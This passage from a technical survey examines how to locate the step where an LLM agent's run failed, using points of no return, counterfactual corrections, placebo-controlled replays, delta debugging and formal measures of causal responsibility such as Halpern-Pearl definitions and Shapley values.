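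The choice of threshold changes where the point of no return falls. In the refund run, a threshold of 0.30 puts it at step 4, 0.15 at step 6, and 0.05 at step 7. No fact about the run makes one of these thresholds correct. A controller could use the level at which continuing is no longer worth the resources it takes, but that level depends on the resources each step uses and the value of a success.

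A test with no threshold might seem simpler. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts a failed piece of reasoning as locally recoverable if at least one new continuation, starting just before the failure, reaches the right answer. More than 20% of the failures met this test. The trouble is that the result depends on how many continuations the experimenter tries. With $K$ of them, the chance of at least one success is

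$$1-(1-V)^K.$$

A position with $V = 0.05$ would pass the test 40% of the time with 10 continuations and 92% of the time with 50. If the test uses a confidence bound instead, extra continuations make the estimate more precise without making the test easier to pass.

### When errors show and when they lock in

Correcting the visible error will not save a run that was lost well before anything looked wrong. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap between the loss and the visible error in failed travel-planning runs. To find when errors became visible, they used fixed rules to compare the agent's plan with the user's requests and the information its tools had returned. The rules found a conflict in 27 of 112 failed runs. In all 27, the wrong value first appeared at the last step, when the agent assembled the itinerary, although it had retrieved the correct value earlier.

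To find the point where errors became irrecoverable, one study kept the first $k$ steps of a run unchanged and had a fixed model finish the task without any feedback. The largest $k$ from which this model succeeded marked that point. The study located it in only 20 cases. It was in the middle of the run in 14 of them, at the first step in 4 and at the last step in 2.

Zhang, Popa and colleagues conclude that errors become irrecoverable early but surface late. The results support this for some runs, but they are hard to reconcile with one another. In the 27 runs with a visible conflict, the correct value was still in the record when the agent wrote the itinerary, so a careful agent that took over just before that step could have used it. If the error became irrecoverable before that point, either it was a different kind of error or the model that took over tended to repeat the oversight. In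 the second case, the point at which recovery failed would depend as much on that model as on the run.

The measurement is also noisy. When Claude Opus 4.5 continued the run only once from each point, the estimated lock-in point was within one step of the majority label in 63% of cases. Estimates based on one attempt per step will often be off by several steps.

### Resuming from an earlier state

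*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea by returning a computer-use agent, which works through the mouse and keyboard, to an earlier state after it fails. The experimenters took desktop tasks that the agent, EvoCUA-32B, had failed, and a language model marked the step where each run first went off track. They then let the agent try again up to five times and compared four starting points: the beginning of the task, the step before the marked error, a random earlier step and a step chosen by another language model.

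Restarting from any of the three points inside the run worked better than restarting from the beginning, though the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. These failed runs therefore contained useful progress before the error. Even restarting from a random earlier step worked better than a complete reset, so an exact label may not be necessary to get some of the benefit.

Bang and colleagues also tested whether agents could go back to an earlier state themselves, instead of having the experimenters do it as in that experiment. They took successful runs, pushed the agent off course for a few steps and checked whether it could restore the earlier state. They judged success by comparing the screens and by replaying the remaining actions of the original run to see whether these still completed the task. When agents carried on with the task as usual, they seldom restored the earlier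 state, and EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time on average. Giving the agents the earlier state as an explicit goal raised the success rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points.

The same model in the same position has a different chance of recovering when its instructions change. An estimate of $V$, like any claim that "this agent" could hardly recover, therefore applies to the whole system, including its prompt. A developer might move the point of no return by adding a sentence to that prompt. An agent can also recover without restoring an earlier state. The agent in the website run could have succeeded by moving its files.

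### Runs that simply stop

Many failed runs contain no step that ruins anything. The agent stops too early, submits incomplete work or runs out of steps. Most of the airline and retail failures that Naagarajan and Streif examined were like this. It seems strange to look for the point after which such a run could not be saved.

One reply is that stopping is itself a step. Success is still possible until the agent submits its work, so there is always a point of no return, even if it is the last step. This is correct, and sometimes the last step is also the right diagnosis, as when a coding agent submits a nearly finished repair without running the tests.

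In other cases the last step explains very little. The agent may have decided much earlier that the task was complete and spent the rest of the run writing a summary. To tell the two situations apart, the experimenter can rerun the agent several times from just before the end. If it usually finishes the task, it originally stopped by bad luck. If it stops again nearly every time, its chance of success was already gone, and the experimenter can look for the earlier step where this happened.

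A step limit can also make a recoverable error look unrecoverable in the record. The longest recovery that Duan and colleagues observed took 78 steps. With a lower limit, the agent would have stopped partway through, and an annotator would have recorded an error from which it did not recover.

### Skill and budget

A more general objection is that the point of no return depends on the agent. Shen and colleagues ran two agents on the same 150 software tasks, eight times each. The stronger agent failed all eight attempts on 28 tasks, and the weaker one on 65. On many of these tasks, the agent probably had little chance of succeeding from the start, so its point of no return comes before its first step. A stronger agent might make the same mistakes and still have plenty of time to recover.

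The step budget has a similar effect. Shen and colleagues normally gave each rerun only the steps that remained in the original run. For ten failed runs of the stronger agent, they also gave every rerun the full 100 steps. The largest value drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four. For the weaker agent, which often used up its budget, the drop moved later in all ten runs. They tested this only for the largest drop, but extra steps should delay the certified point too, since they give the agent more chances to succeed.

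Defenders can accept this objection, because whether a run can be saved does depend on who is trying to save it and how much time they have. A controller deciding whether to continue needs the answer for its own agent and remaining budget, so the measurement is useful because it depends on them. A company deciding which actions should need human approval has more use for the dead end, which stays at the same step when the company replaces its model. The objection does rule out benchmark labels that give only a record and a step number, without specifying an agent, budget or threshold.

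Even with those three things fixed, the most damaging step can come before the one that made the run impossible to save. In the refund run, $V$ had fallen from 0.80 to 0.20 before the agent skipped the check at step 6, so it had already lost three quarters of its original chance. Skipping the check removed another eighth of that original chance. It became too late for this agent at step 6, but a developer who wants to know which change would have helped the customer most would look first at step 4, where the agent settled on the outdated rule.

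## The step whose correction would have changed the outcome

Asking which change would have helped the customer most means looking for a cause in the ordinary sense, something without which the outcome would have been different. David Hume gave a version of this test in 1748, and English courts still use it. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic went to a hospital, where the doctor on duty sent him home without examining him, and he died a few hours later. The judge found the doctor negligent, but the watchman's widow lost her case because her husband would probably have died even with proper treatment.

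An agent's mistake can be irrelevant to a failure if the run would have failed without it. A well-known weakness of this test is that it identifies neither mistake when two are each enough to ruin a run, because the run would still fail if only one were corrected.

### The Who&When definition

The Who&When benchmark turns the "but for" test into a definition. Take a failed run $\tau$ with action $a_t$ at step $t$. Keep everything before step $t$, replace $a_t$ with a correct action $a'_t$, and let the rest of the run unfold again. Write $\tau[t \leftarrow a'_t]$ for the new run and $Y$ for the outcome, with 1 for success. A mistake at step $t$ is a decisive error if

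$$Y(\tau) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad Y(\tau[t \leftarrow a'_t]) = 1.$$

Several steps may pass this test, so the benchmark asks for the earliest:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : t \text{ is a decisive error in } \tau\,\}.$$

The agent that acted at $t^*$ counts as the responsible agent. The benchmark's annotators read each record and judged what a correct action would have led to. They did not restart any agents.

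The test is less definite than its notation makes it look, because somebody has to supply the replacement action. That action could be a small fix, such as opening the right document, or it could contain the whole answer. If a run ends with the agent submitting a wrong answer, replacing that last action with the right answer always produces a success, however bad the earlier work was.

The outcome also depends on how the run continues after the correction. Under the definition in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the original system re-executes everything from the corrected step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lets the later steps "unfold accordingly" and uses a language model to judge how they would have gone. If that judgment assumes a competent continuation, it may differ from the result of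 rerunning the actual agent.

An agent that acts partly at random may succeed in three out of five reruns after the same correction. The experimenter has to decide how many reruns to make and what success rate counts as changing the outcome.

### When the decisive error is just the first mistake

The choice of who continues the run after the correction can by itself determine the answer. Suppose that every action after the correction is correct, and that the task stays solvable until a mistake makes it unsolvable, so a run with no mistakes always succeeds. Let $m$ be the step of the first mistake.

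Correcting step $m$ produces a run with no mistakes, because the steps before $m$ were already correct and the later ones are correct by assumption. That run succeeds, so $m$ is a decisive error. No earlier step can be a decisive error, because there is no earlier mistake to correct. The earliest decisive error is therefore always the first deviation, so $t^* = m$.

This argument doesn't depend on what the agent did after step $m$. The agent might have repaired the mistake two steps later and failed for an unrelated reason, and $m$ would still be the answer. So the definition has the same main problem as the first deviation. It also depends heavily on the requirement that the step be a mistake. Without that requirement, an experimenter could replace a good first action with another good one, continue flawlessly, and conclude that every failure began at step 1.

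The Who&When annotators often labeled a step later than the earliest fault Claude found in the same run, so they do not seem to have assumed that the agent would make no further mistakes after a correction.

The answer can change if the same agent continues after the correction. In the airline case from Qi and colleagues, the agent searched for flights carelessly at step 9 and offered a forbidden upgrade at step 25. Suppose, using invented rates, that after a correction at step 9 the agent would still offer the upgrade in most reruns and succeed in only 20% of them, while after a correction at step 25 it would succeed in 90%. If the agent has to succeed in at least half of the reruns for a correction to count, the earliest decisive error is at step 25.

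The length of the run also matters. In the earlier model of independent steps, an agent with $p = 0.99$ and a repair rate of 0.6 makes a fatal mistake at 0.4% of steps, so even a perfect correction 100 steps before the end leads to success only $0.996^{100} = 67\%$ of the time. With $p = 0.95$ the figure is 13%, and no correction more than 34 steps before the end gives even a 50% chance of success. For an unreliable agent on a long task, this version of the definition places the label closer to the end of the run, because after an early correction the agent still has too many chances to fail. As the agent improves, the label moves back towards the first mistake.

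### Trying corrections at every step

Several research groups now carry out the corrections instead of imagining them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, did this to produce training data. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, saw a failed run, any error messages and the correct solution to the task. Starting at the first step, it proposed a small correction that was not supposed to give away the solution. The system then regenerated the later steps. If the new run succeeded, the search stopped and that step became the label, and if not, the search moved on to the next step. (The equation in the paper has the codes for success and failure the wrong way round, but the algorithm has them right.)

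The search is biased towards early steps because it tries a replacement at each step without first establishing that the original action was wrong, and it accepts a single success. In the refund run, step 1 is correct and the agent succeeds 80% of the time from there. If the model returned roughly the same action, the new run would succeed with probability 0.80, and the search would label step 1, "reads the ticket", as the step where the failure began. It would reach the outdated policy at step 2 only in the remaining 20% of cases. The bias matters less for tasks the agent nearly always fails, because a new attempt seldom succeeds by luck.

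Zhang and colleagues used these labels and others described below to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find the decisive error from the record alone. On the hand-built part of Who&When, the model found the labelled step in 20.7% of runs, compared with 19.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, when neither saw the correct solution. On the automatically built part, it scored 37.3% and Claude scored 38.8%. Its written diagnoses still helped agents on later attempts, with gains of 4.8 to 14.2 points, so a diagnosis can be useful without naming the exact step that annotators chose.

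Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, try several corrections at each step. Their *causal responsibility score* for step $t$ is

$$R_t = \max_{k = 1,\dots,K} Y\bigl(\tau[t \leftarrow a_t^{(k)}]\bigr),$$

where $a_t^{(1)}, \dots, a_t^{(K)}$ are edits proposed by a language model. The score is 1 if any of the $K$ edits leads to success and 0 otherwise. They used $K = 3$, and among the edits that worked they kept the smallest. Across four benchmarks of mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing, they repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

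As with the test of local recoverability, extra attempts make a pass more likely, so a step that did not cause the failure can easily score 1. Rewording the correct arithmetic at step 5 of the refund run three times would produce at least one success 49% of the time.

The reruns in this study were also often hypothetical. Programs could be run again, but for the web-search and medical questions, a language model predicted what the corrected run would have produced. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 of those repairs by hand on each benchmark and confirmed 90.9% and 86.2% of the claimed successes.

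The prompt also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer made little difference in mathematics and slightly improved the results in programming. On the web-search questions, however, it lowered the repair rate, which had been only 21.9%, by 21 percentage points. Most of those repairs therefore seem to have depended on knowing the answer, which makes them weak evidence about where the agent went wrong.

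A repair can succeed without locating the step where the failure began. On the programming tasks, a simple method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own solution repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for step-by-step edits, though it rewrote much more of the code.

### Testing a suspected step

Testing every step of a long run takes many reruns, but an experimenter can avoid most of them by starting with a suspected step. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model diagnose a likely error, write a patch for that diagnosis and replay the run with the patch. It then uses whether the outcome changed as evidence for a revised diagnosis. On four benchmarks, this method located errors more accurately than other methods built on the same model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls.

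Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, first divide a run into *trials*, each a plan and the steps that carry it out. They worked mainly with Magentic-One, whose orchestrator often abandons one plan and starts another. For each trial, a model proposes a faulty step and edits the orchestrator's plan or its message to another agent. The system then restores the state before that step and continues the run three times. Two successes out of three count as validating the diagnosis. If the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs and still make little progress, the diagnosis counts as refuted. Most other results are inconclusive.

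Edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the Who&When tasks, 27.5% on a set of easier assistant questions and 49.0% on mathematics problems. None of these figures has a placebo for comparison, so we don't know how many runs would have succeeded after a restart with no edit. In the refund run, an edit at step 2 that changed nothing would pass the two-out-of-three test 84% of the time.

On the Who&When tasks, around 60% of the results were inconclusive. In one case, the edited message included an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the web-browsing agent had no command for this and scrolled down a single page. The diagnosis could still have been right, because a correction can also fail when the agent is unable to carry it out. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, the method solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

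They also reviewed 29 of the original Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own error. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step (some runs had more than one problem). Sometimes different edits could each repair the same run. The definition selects the earliest of these steps, which gives a unique label, but being earliest doesn't show that a step mattered more than the others.

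### Putting the error in

An experimenter can plant an error instead of searching for one. Zhang and colleagues took successful runs, corrupted the action at a randomly chosen step and regenerated the steps after it. If the new run failed, they labelled the corrupted step as the error. Together with the search through failed runs, this method gave them more than 2,000 labelled runs.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale, with 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. Its pipeline replays the start of a successful run exactly and only then injects the error. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) explains that the pipeline does this because regenerating the whole run, as *Who&When Pro* argues AgenTracer does, can also change the steps before the error. It also notes that, among the methods it reviewed that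 actually rerun the agent, none reports how often its restored runs match the originals.

Injecting an error into a successful run gives the error a known location, but it may not have caused the failure that follows. Suppose an agent succeeded in a run but had only a 60% chance of doing so from the chosen step. If the experimenter restarts the agent from that step with a harmless change, it will still fail 40% of the time, and under a rule that requires only one failure, the change will be wrongly identified as the cause. Replaying the original action a few times would reveal the problem. Injected errors may also be easier to spot than the ones agents make naturally, since nothing in the agent's own reasoning led up to them.

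### ReplayRCA and its placebo

The missing control is the central feature of Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*. Their benchmark tests whether a model can read a failed run and repair it with one action. It restores the state before the chosen step $t$, executes the proposed action $a'$ and lets the original agent continue. It then does the same with the agent's own action $a_t$, which is the placebo. The score, called *causal repair*, is

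$$100 \times \frac{S(a') - S(a_t)}{5},$$

where $S(a)$ is the number of successes when the agent continues five times after action $a$ at the chosen step. The difference removes successes that the agent would have had anyway on a second try. Canale and Soulis write that no earlier method they discuss reports a paired placebo at the same step. That may be true of the pairing, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe REFLECT as having placebo and wrong-step controls.

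The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock levels. The simulation is deterministic. Before each test, the program repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every response matches the original. The model making the diagnosis is given the whole run and told that it failed, but not why. It can replace one tool call but cannot send the agent advice. The program discards or shortens free text, which largely prevents a correction from containing a full set of instructions.

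Canale and Soulis kept only systematic failures, meaning the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and at least four of five continuations in which it repeated its own first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. One small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of them.

Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and at the maximum Haiku scored +47.4. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation, as one would expect if some runs contain several independent mistakes.

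Restarting the agent at a random step with its own action, as a placebo, led to success 27.7% of the time, even though these were systematic failures. The placebo succeeded less often at the steps the models chose, and subtracting its success rate lowered their scores by 2 to 12 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the fourth-highest success rate after its corrections but ranked ninth after this subtraction.

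The results can depend heavily on which step is changed. In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an email that the final check rejected. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent failed all five times. It had succeeded in three of five when it repeated its own refund, so the score was −60. Two Claude models made the agent look up an order it needed at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none for the placebo. Steps 34 and 43 were therefore both reasonable places to repair the run. With only five continuations each, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

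Agreement with other models was a poor predictor of success. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair.

Canale and Soulis also tested always naming the last step, a shortcut that does well on some labelled benchmarks. They made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of each run but let it choose the action, and its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. But when models chose the last step themselves, the agent succeeded 90% of the time. Most of those runs were missing just one action at the end, so the last step was a good place to add it.

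### Explaining a failure and preventing one

In the second half of ReplayRCA, the model acts as a live supervisor. The model sees each irreversible action before the agent executes it and may replace one action per run, without knowing how the run will end. The 62 failing runs are mixed with 25 successful ones, and each intervention deducts five points.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest net score, +29.1, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at +27.5. The supervisors seldom interfered with runs that were going well, except for GPT-6 Luna, which interfered in 8 of 25.

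Four models each tried to explain the same 62 failures afterwards and to prevent them during the run. For three of the models, the two scores did not differ detectably. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures but scored 14.5 points lower at preventing them (95% interval 5 to 23), not counting the drawbacks of intervening. Having fewer steps to choose from during the run does not explain the gap, because 90% of the corrections it made afterwards were at steps where a live supervisor could also have acted.

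GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions tended to come early, and 81% of them made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Reading the right document helps only if the agent then uses it correctly. When GPT-6.1 Sol knew the whole run, it placed its correction at the harmful action, which left the agent less to get wrong. This result fits the earlier calculation that a correction's success depends more on the agent when more steps remain after it, but one model in one simulated shop is not much to generalise from.

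### The best place to intervene in the refund run

A placebo also changes the answer in the refund example. The table gives invented success rates for correcting each of the four steps where the agent went wrong. The placebo repeats the agent's own action, so its success rate is the value of $V$ after that step.

| Step corrected | Correction | Success after correction | Placebo success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
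| 2 | Open the current policy | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Adopt the current rule | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Make the required check | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 7 | Refund the right amount | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

After any one of the four corrections, the run would usually succeed. If a success rate above one half is enough to call an error decisive, the earliest decisive error is step 2, although the agent would have succeeded three times out of four without that correction. If the gain over the placebo has to exceed one half, the earliest decisive error is step 4. The largest gain comes from correcting step 7, where the money leaves the account.

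It would be odd to say that the failure began at step 7, since the agent was by then doing what its earlier reasoning implied. Splitting the gain in two explains why the number is so high there. Write $C_t$ for the success rate after a correction at step $t$. Then

$$C_t - V(h_t) = \underbrace{\bigl[C_t - V(h_{t-1})\bigr]}_{\text{help from the correction}} + \underbrace{\bigl[V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)\bigr]}_{\text{value drop}}.$$

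At step 4, the gain of 0.60 consists of 0.10 in help and 0.50 in value drop. At step 7, the gain of 0.80 consists of 0.70 in help and 0.10 in value drop. The agent's chances were already poor before it paid, and most of the gain at step 7 comes from someone else supplying an amount the agent would almost never have worked out. A late correction can therefore look powerful because the person making it knows a lot.

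Canale and Soulis accept this limitation. In their example, an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, and their score gives credit for a successful repair at either step. To learn why the agent reached the payment with the wrong amount, a developer needs the value drop, or a similar measure, as well as the gain.

### Delta debugging and cause transitions

Programmers automated this kind of experiment long before language-model agents existed. In 1999 Andreas Zeller introduced *delta debugging*, which searches the differences between a working case and a failing case. It applies some of the differences, tests the result, and keeps narrowing the set until it finds a small group that makes the program fail. In Zeller's first demonstration, a new release of a widely used debugger had 178,000 changed lines, and the method traced a failure to a single change within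 a few hours. Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt later applied it to a crash in the Mozilla web browser, reducing 95 user actions to three and 896 lines of a web page to one.

In *Locating Causes of Program Failures* (2005), Holger Cleve and Zeller extended the method to the program's state during a run. They paused a successful run and a failing run at the same point and copied values from one into the other to see which variables determined whether the run failed. They repeated this at different points and found that one variable is often responsible for a while before another takes over. They called the moment of this change a *cause transition*.

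Their example is a small sorting program that puts a 0 into its output when given two numbers. At first the relevant difference is the program's argument count, which is 3 because it includes the program's name. Once the sorting function starts, it is a stray 0 stored just past the end of the list. The transition happens at the call to that function, which is the bug because the programmer passed the full count instead of subtracting one.

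Cleve and Zeller tested the method on a standard collection of small C programs with planted bugs. In about 36% of the test runs, a programmer who started from the cause transitions would have found the bug after reading at most a tenth of the code. The best earlier method achieved this in about 17%.

Agents are harder to study this way than deterministic programs, which give the same result every time and so need only one test per change. An agent needs many reruns. An experimenter can also swap a program's variables one at a time, but an agent's history is mostly text in which the same wrong belief may appear in a dozen places, and correcting it in one place may have no effect.

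Even so, the refund run has a similar structure. The document the agent opened led to the rule it adopted, which led to the amount it computed and then to the wrong payment. The agent computed that amount at step 5, and its arithmetic was correct. A causal chain can pass through a step that contains no mistake, so someone who has traced the whole chain must still decide which step was at fault.

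## Responsibility divided over several steps

Four mistakes and one correct calculation led to the wrong refund. The first deviation, the point of no return and the decisive error are each a single step. Another approach is to divide responsibility for the failure among all the steps that led to it.

### Shares of the lost chance

Value drops already give such a division. In the sum of all the drops in a run, every intermediate value of $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

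$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)\bigr] = V(h_0) - V(h_T).$$

On a failed run $V(h_T)$ is 0, so the drops add up to the agent's original chance of success. Shen and colleagues divide each drop by that chance and call the result the step's *responsibility share*. In the refund run, the drops at steps 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 are 0.05, 0.50, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, which sum to 0.80. Step 4 has a share of 62.5%, steps 6 and 7 have 12.5% each, and steps 2 and 5 have about 6% each.

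A share can be negative. Suppose the agent had begun to doubt the old rule at step 5, so that $V$ rose from 0.25 to 0.45 before the run failed anyway. Step 5 would have a share of −25%, and the shares of the other steps would add up to 125%.

Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of all the positive drops, and *erosion* otherwise. The refund run is a cliff, but 30 of the 47 failures they measured were erosion. Reporting only one step for an erosion run leaves out most of the loss.

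The value drop is closely related to the *advantage* of an action in reinforcement learning, which is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's average action in the same situation. $V(h_{t-1})$ is that average, since it covers everything the agent might do next. In a deterministic environment, an action always gets the same response, so the chance of success once the agent has chosen the action is $V(h_t)$. The advantage is then $V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})$, the negative of the value drop.

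Suppose, for example, that at step 4 the agent adopts the current rule five times in six and then succeeds 85% of the time. The rest of the time it adopts the outdated rule and succeeds 25% of the time. The average success rate is 0.75, which is the value of $V$ before the step. Adopting the outdated rule lowers $V$ to 0.25, and this drop of 0.50 measures how much worse the choice was than the agent's usual behaviour.

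An agent that always adopted the outdated rule after opening the old policy would have a $V$ of 0.25 both before and after step 4. The drop at step 4 would be zero, and the loss would move back to step 2. If the agent also opened the old policy every time, its chance would be low from the start and no step would account for the loss. Value drops are therefore good at locating occasional mistakes but bad at locating those the agent makes consistently. Shen and colleagues treat a task as doomed from the start if the agent passes it at most one time in eight, and they don't look for a responsible step in such tasks.

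In a partly random environment, the drop in $V$ can differ from the action's advantage. Suppose the agent always looks up the order at step 3, but this time the service times out and $V$ falls from 0.75 to 0.55. The lookup has an advantage of zero because the agent always does it, so a trainer who penalised the agent for the drop of 0.20 would be penalising it for bad luck.

### Two mistakes in one run

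Tests that change one step at a time can fail when a run contains more than one mistake that matters. For example, an agent that pays suppliers' invoices might use an old bank account and also enter the wrong amount in the same run. Either mistake alone would ruin the payment, so neither passes the but-for test.

In another failed run, the agent enters the wrong payment amount and then skips a check that would have caught it. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, so each looks fully responsible, and adding their effects counts the same failure twice. Liao and colleagues label only the earlier mistake, which leaves out how the two combined.

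These descriptions assume that the other mistake stays in place. If the agent continues after the correction, it chooses its later actions again. If someone corrected the account, an agent that enters the wrong amount only 30% of the time would usually succeed. The difficulty is therefore greatest for mistakes that the agent makes nearly every time.

### Causes under a contingency

Philosophers and computer scientists worked on both kinds of case long before anyone had to debug a language-model agent. The most influential formal treatment is by Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe a situation with *structural equations*, which state how each variable depends on others, and then ask whether one event was an *actual cause* of another. Their definition has three conditions:

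- The event and the outcome both happened.
- Under some contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables, the outcome would have been different without the event. The contingency must not prevent the outcome while the event is in place.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match can be a cause of a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing cannot.

In their example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest. If either match is enough to burn the forest down, the forest would have burned without the first match. But the fire does depend on the first match under the contingency that the second arsonist never dropped his, so the first match is a cause, and by the same argument so is the second. If the fire needs both matches, each is a cause by the ordinary but-for test, without any contingency. In the same way, the wrong account and the wrong amount are both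 causes of the failed payment.

Deciding which contingencies to allow is the hard part. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. When either match alone would have started the fire, the cause is the pair of matches, and each match is only part of it. This version distinguishes two mistakes that were each sufficient from two that were both necessary, whereas the earlier definition gives the same answer in both cases.

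Halpern applies the definition to two companies that pollute a river, and the same reasoning fits an agent that runs out of steps after two pointless detours. If the detours took 30 and 20 steps, which of them counts as a cause depends on how many more steps the agent needed to finish. If it needed 15 more, avoiding either detour would have saved the run, so each is a cause. If it needed 25 more, only the longer detour is a cause. If it needed 45 more, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are.

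Responsibility is harder to divide in agent runs because later actions respond to earlier ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, discuss a story in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is already there. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, yet an analyst who holds the poisoning fixed would conclude that the antidote saved the victim's life. The paper proposes a definition that takes account of what each decision-maker was responding to. In a simulated card game, correcting for such cases changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

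They also point out that when agents act partly at random, several causal models can fit the same behaviour and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular run. Rerunning a language-model agent can estimate how often a correction helps, but it can't establish whether the correction would have helped in the original run.

### Degree of responsibility

On these definitions an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. The event's *degree of responsibility* is

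$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or 0 if it isn't a cause at all. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so $k = 0$ and the degree is 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

For the payment with the wrong account and the wrong amount, the outcome depends on either mistake only once the other is corrected, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. When the agent enters a wrong amount and skips the check, each mistake has a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1. A developer can use them as a rough guide to how many repairs are needed, since a degree of 1/2 means that one other thing must change too.

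Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But it depends only on the smallest set of changes, so it misses some differences. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an abstract example that fits a more complicated payment. Suppose an invoice states the wrong amount, the agent skips two checks that would each have caught this, and it also uses the wrong account. To save the payment, someone must correct the account and restore either check. The two skipped checks and the wrong account each have a degree of 1/2, even though every repair must include correcting the account.

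Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*, whose degree they define as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the decision-maker considered possible before acting. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may have full responsibility but no blame if she had no reason to suspect the side effect. A lawyer could still argue that she should have known, and calculate her blame from the beliefs she should have had. Similarly, whether an agent deserves a penalty for opening an outdated policy depends on whether the document showed its date.

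### The Shapley value

The main rival is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in the set $S$ keep their actual actions and the agent chooses all the others afresh. Start with no steps fixed, then fix them one at a time in some order and note how much each one raises the probability of failure. The Shapley value of step $i$ is the average of its contributions over all $n!$ orders:

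$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(\text{steps before } i \text{, and } i) - v(\text{steps before } i)\bigr].$$

The values add up to the rise in the probability of failure. Steps that contribute equally in every combination get equal values, and a step that never changes that probability gets zero. For the payment with two skipped checks and a wrong account, the account would get 2/3 and each check 1/6 if the choices were deterministic.

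Now suppose the agent makes each of two mistakes 30% of the time, independently, and the run fails only if it makes both. The probability of failure is 0.09 when neither mistake is held in place, 0.30 when one is, and 1 when both are. Whichever mistake the analyst holds in place first adds 0.21, and the other adds 0.70. Averaging over the two orders gives each mistake a Shapley value of 0.455. The value drop uses only the order in which the mistakes happened, so it assigns 0.21 to the earlier one and 0.70 to the later one.

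Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this relationship in *SPRM*. If steps can be added only in the order they occurred, Shapley credit reduces to the difference in value from one step to the next. A value drop is this difference with its sign reversed.

The table compares the methods for two mistakes that the agent makes at these rates. The first number in each cell is for the earlier mistake.

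| Method | Run fails only if both occur | Either mistake is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one mistake, keep the other | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Share of the value drop | 23% and 77% | 100% and 0% |
| Share of the Shapley value | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

The two mistakes have equal Shapley values in both columns. This seems fair, but it doesn't show whether a developer needs to make one repair or two. The degree of responsibility differs between the columns. The value drop depends on when each mistake occurs, and when either mistake is enough to cause failure, the drop is zero for the later one because the run was already lost.

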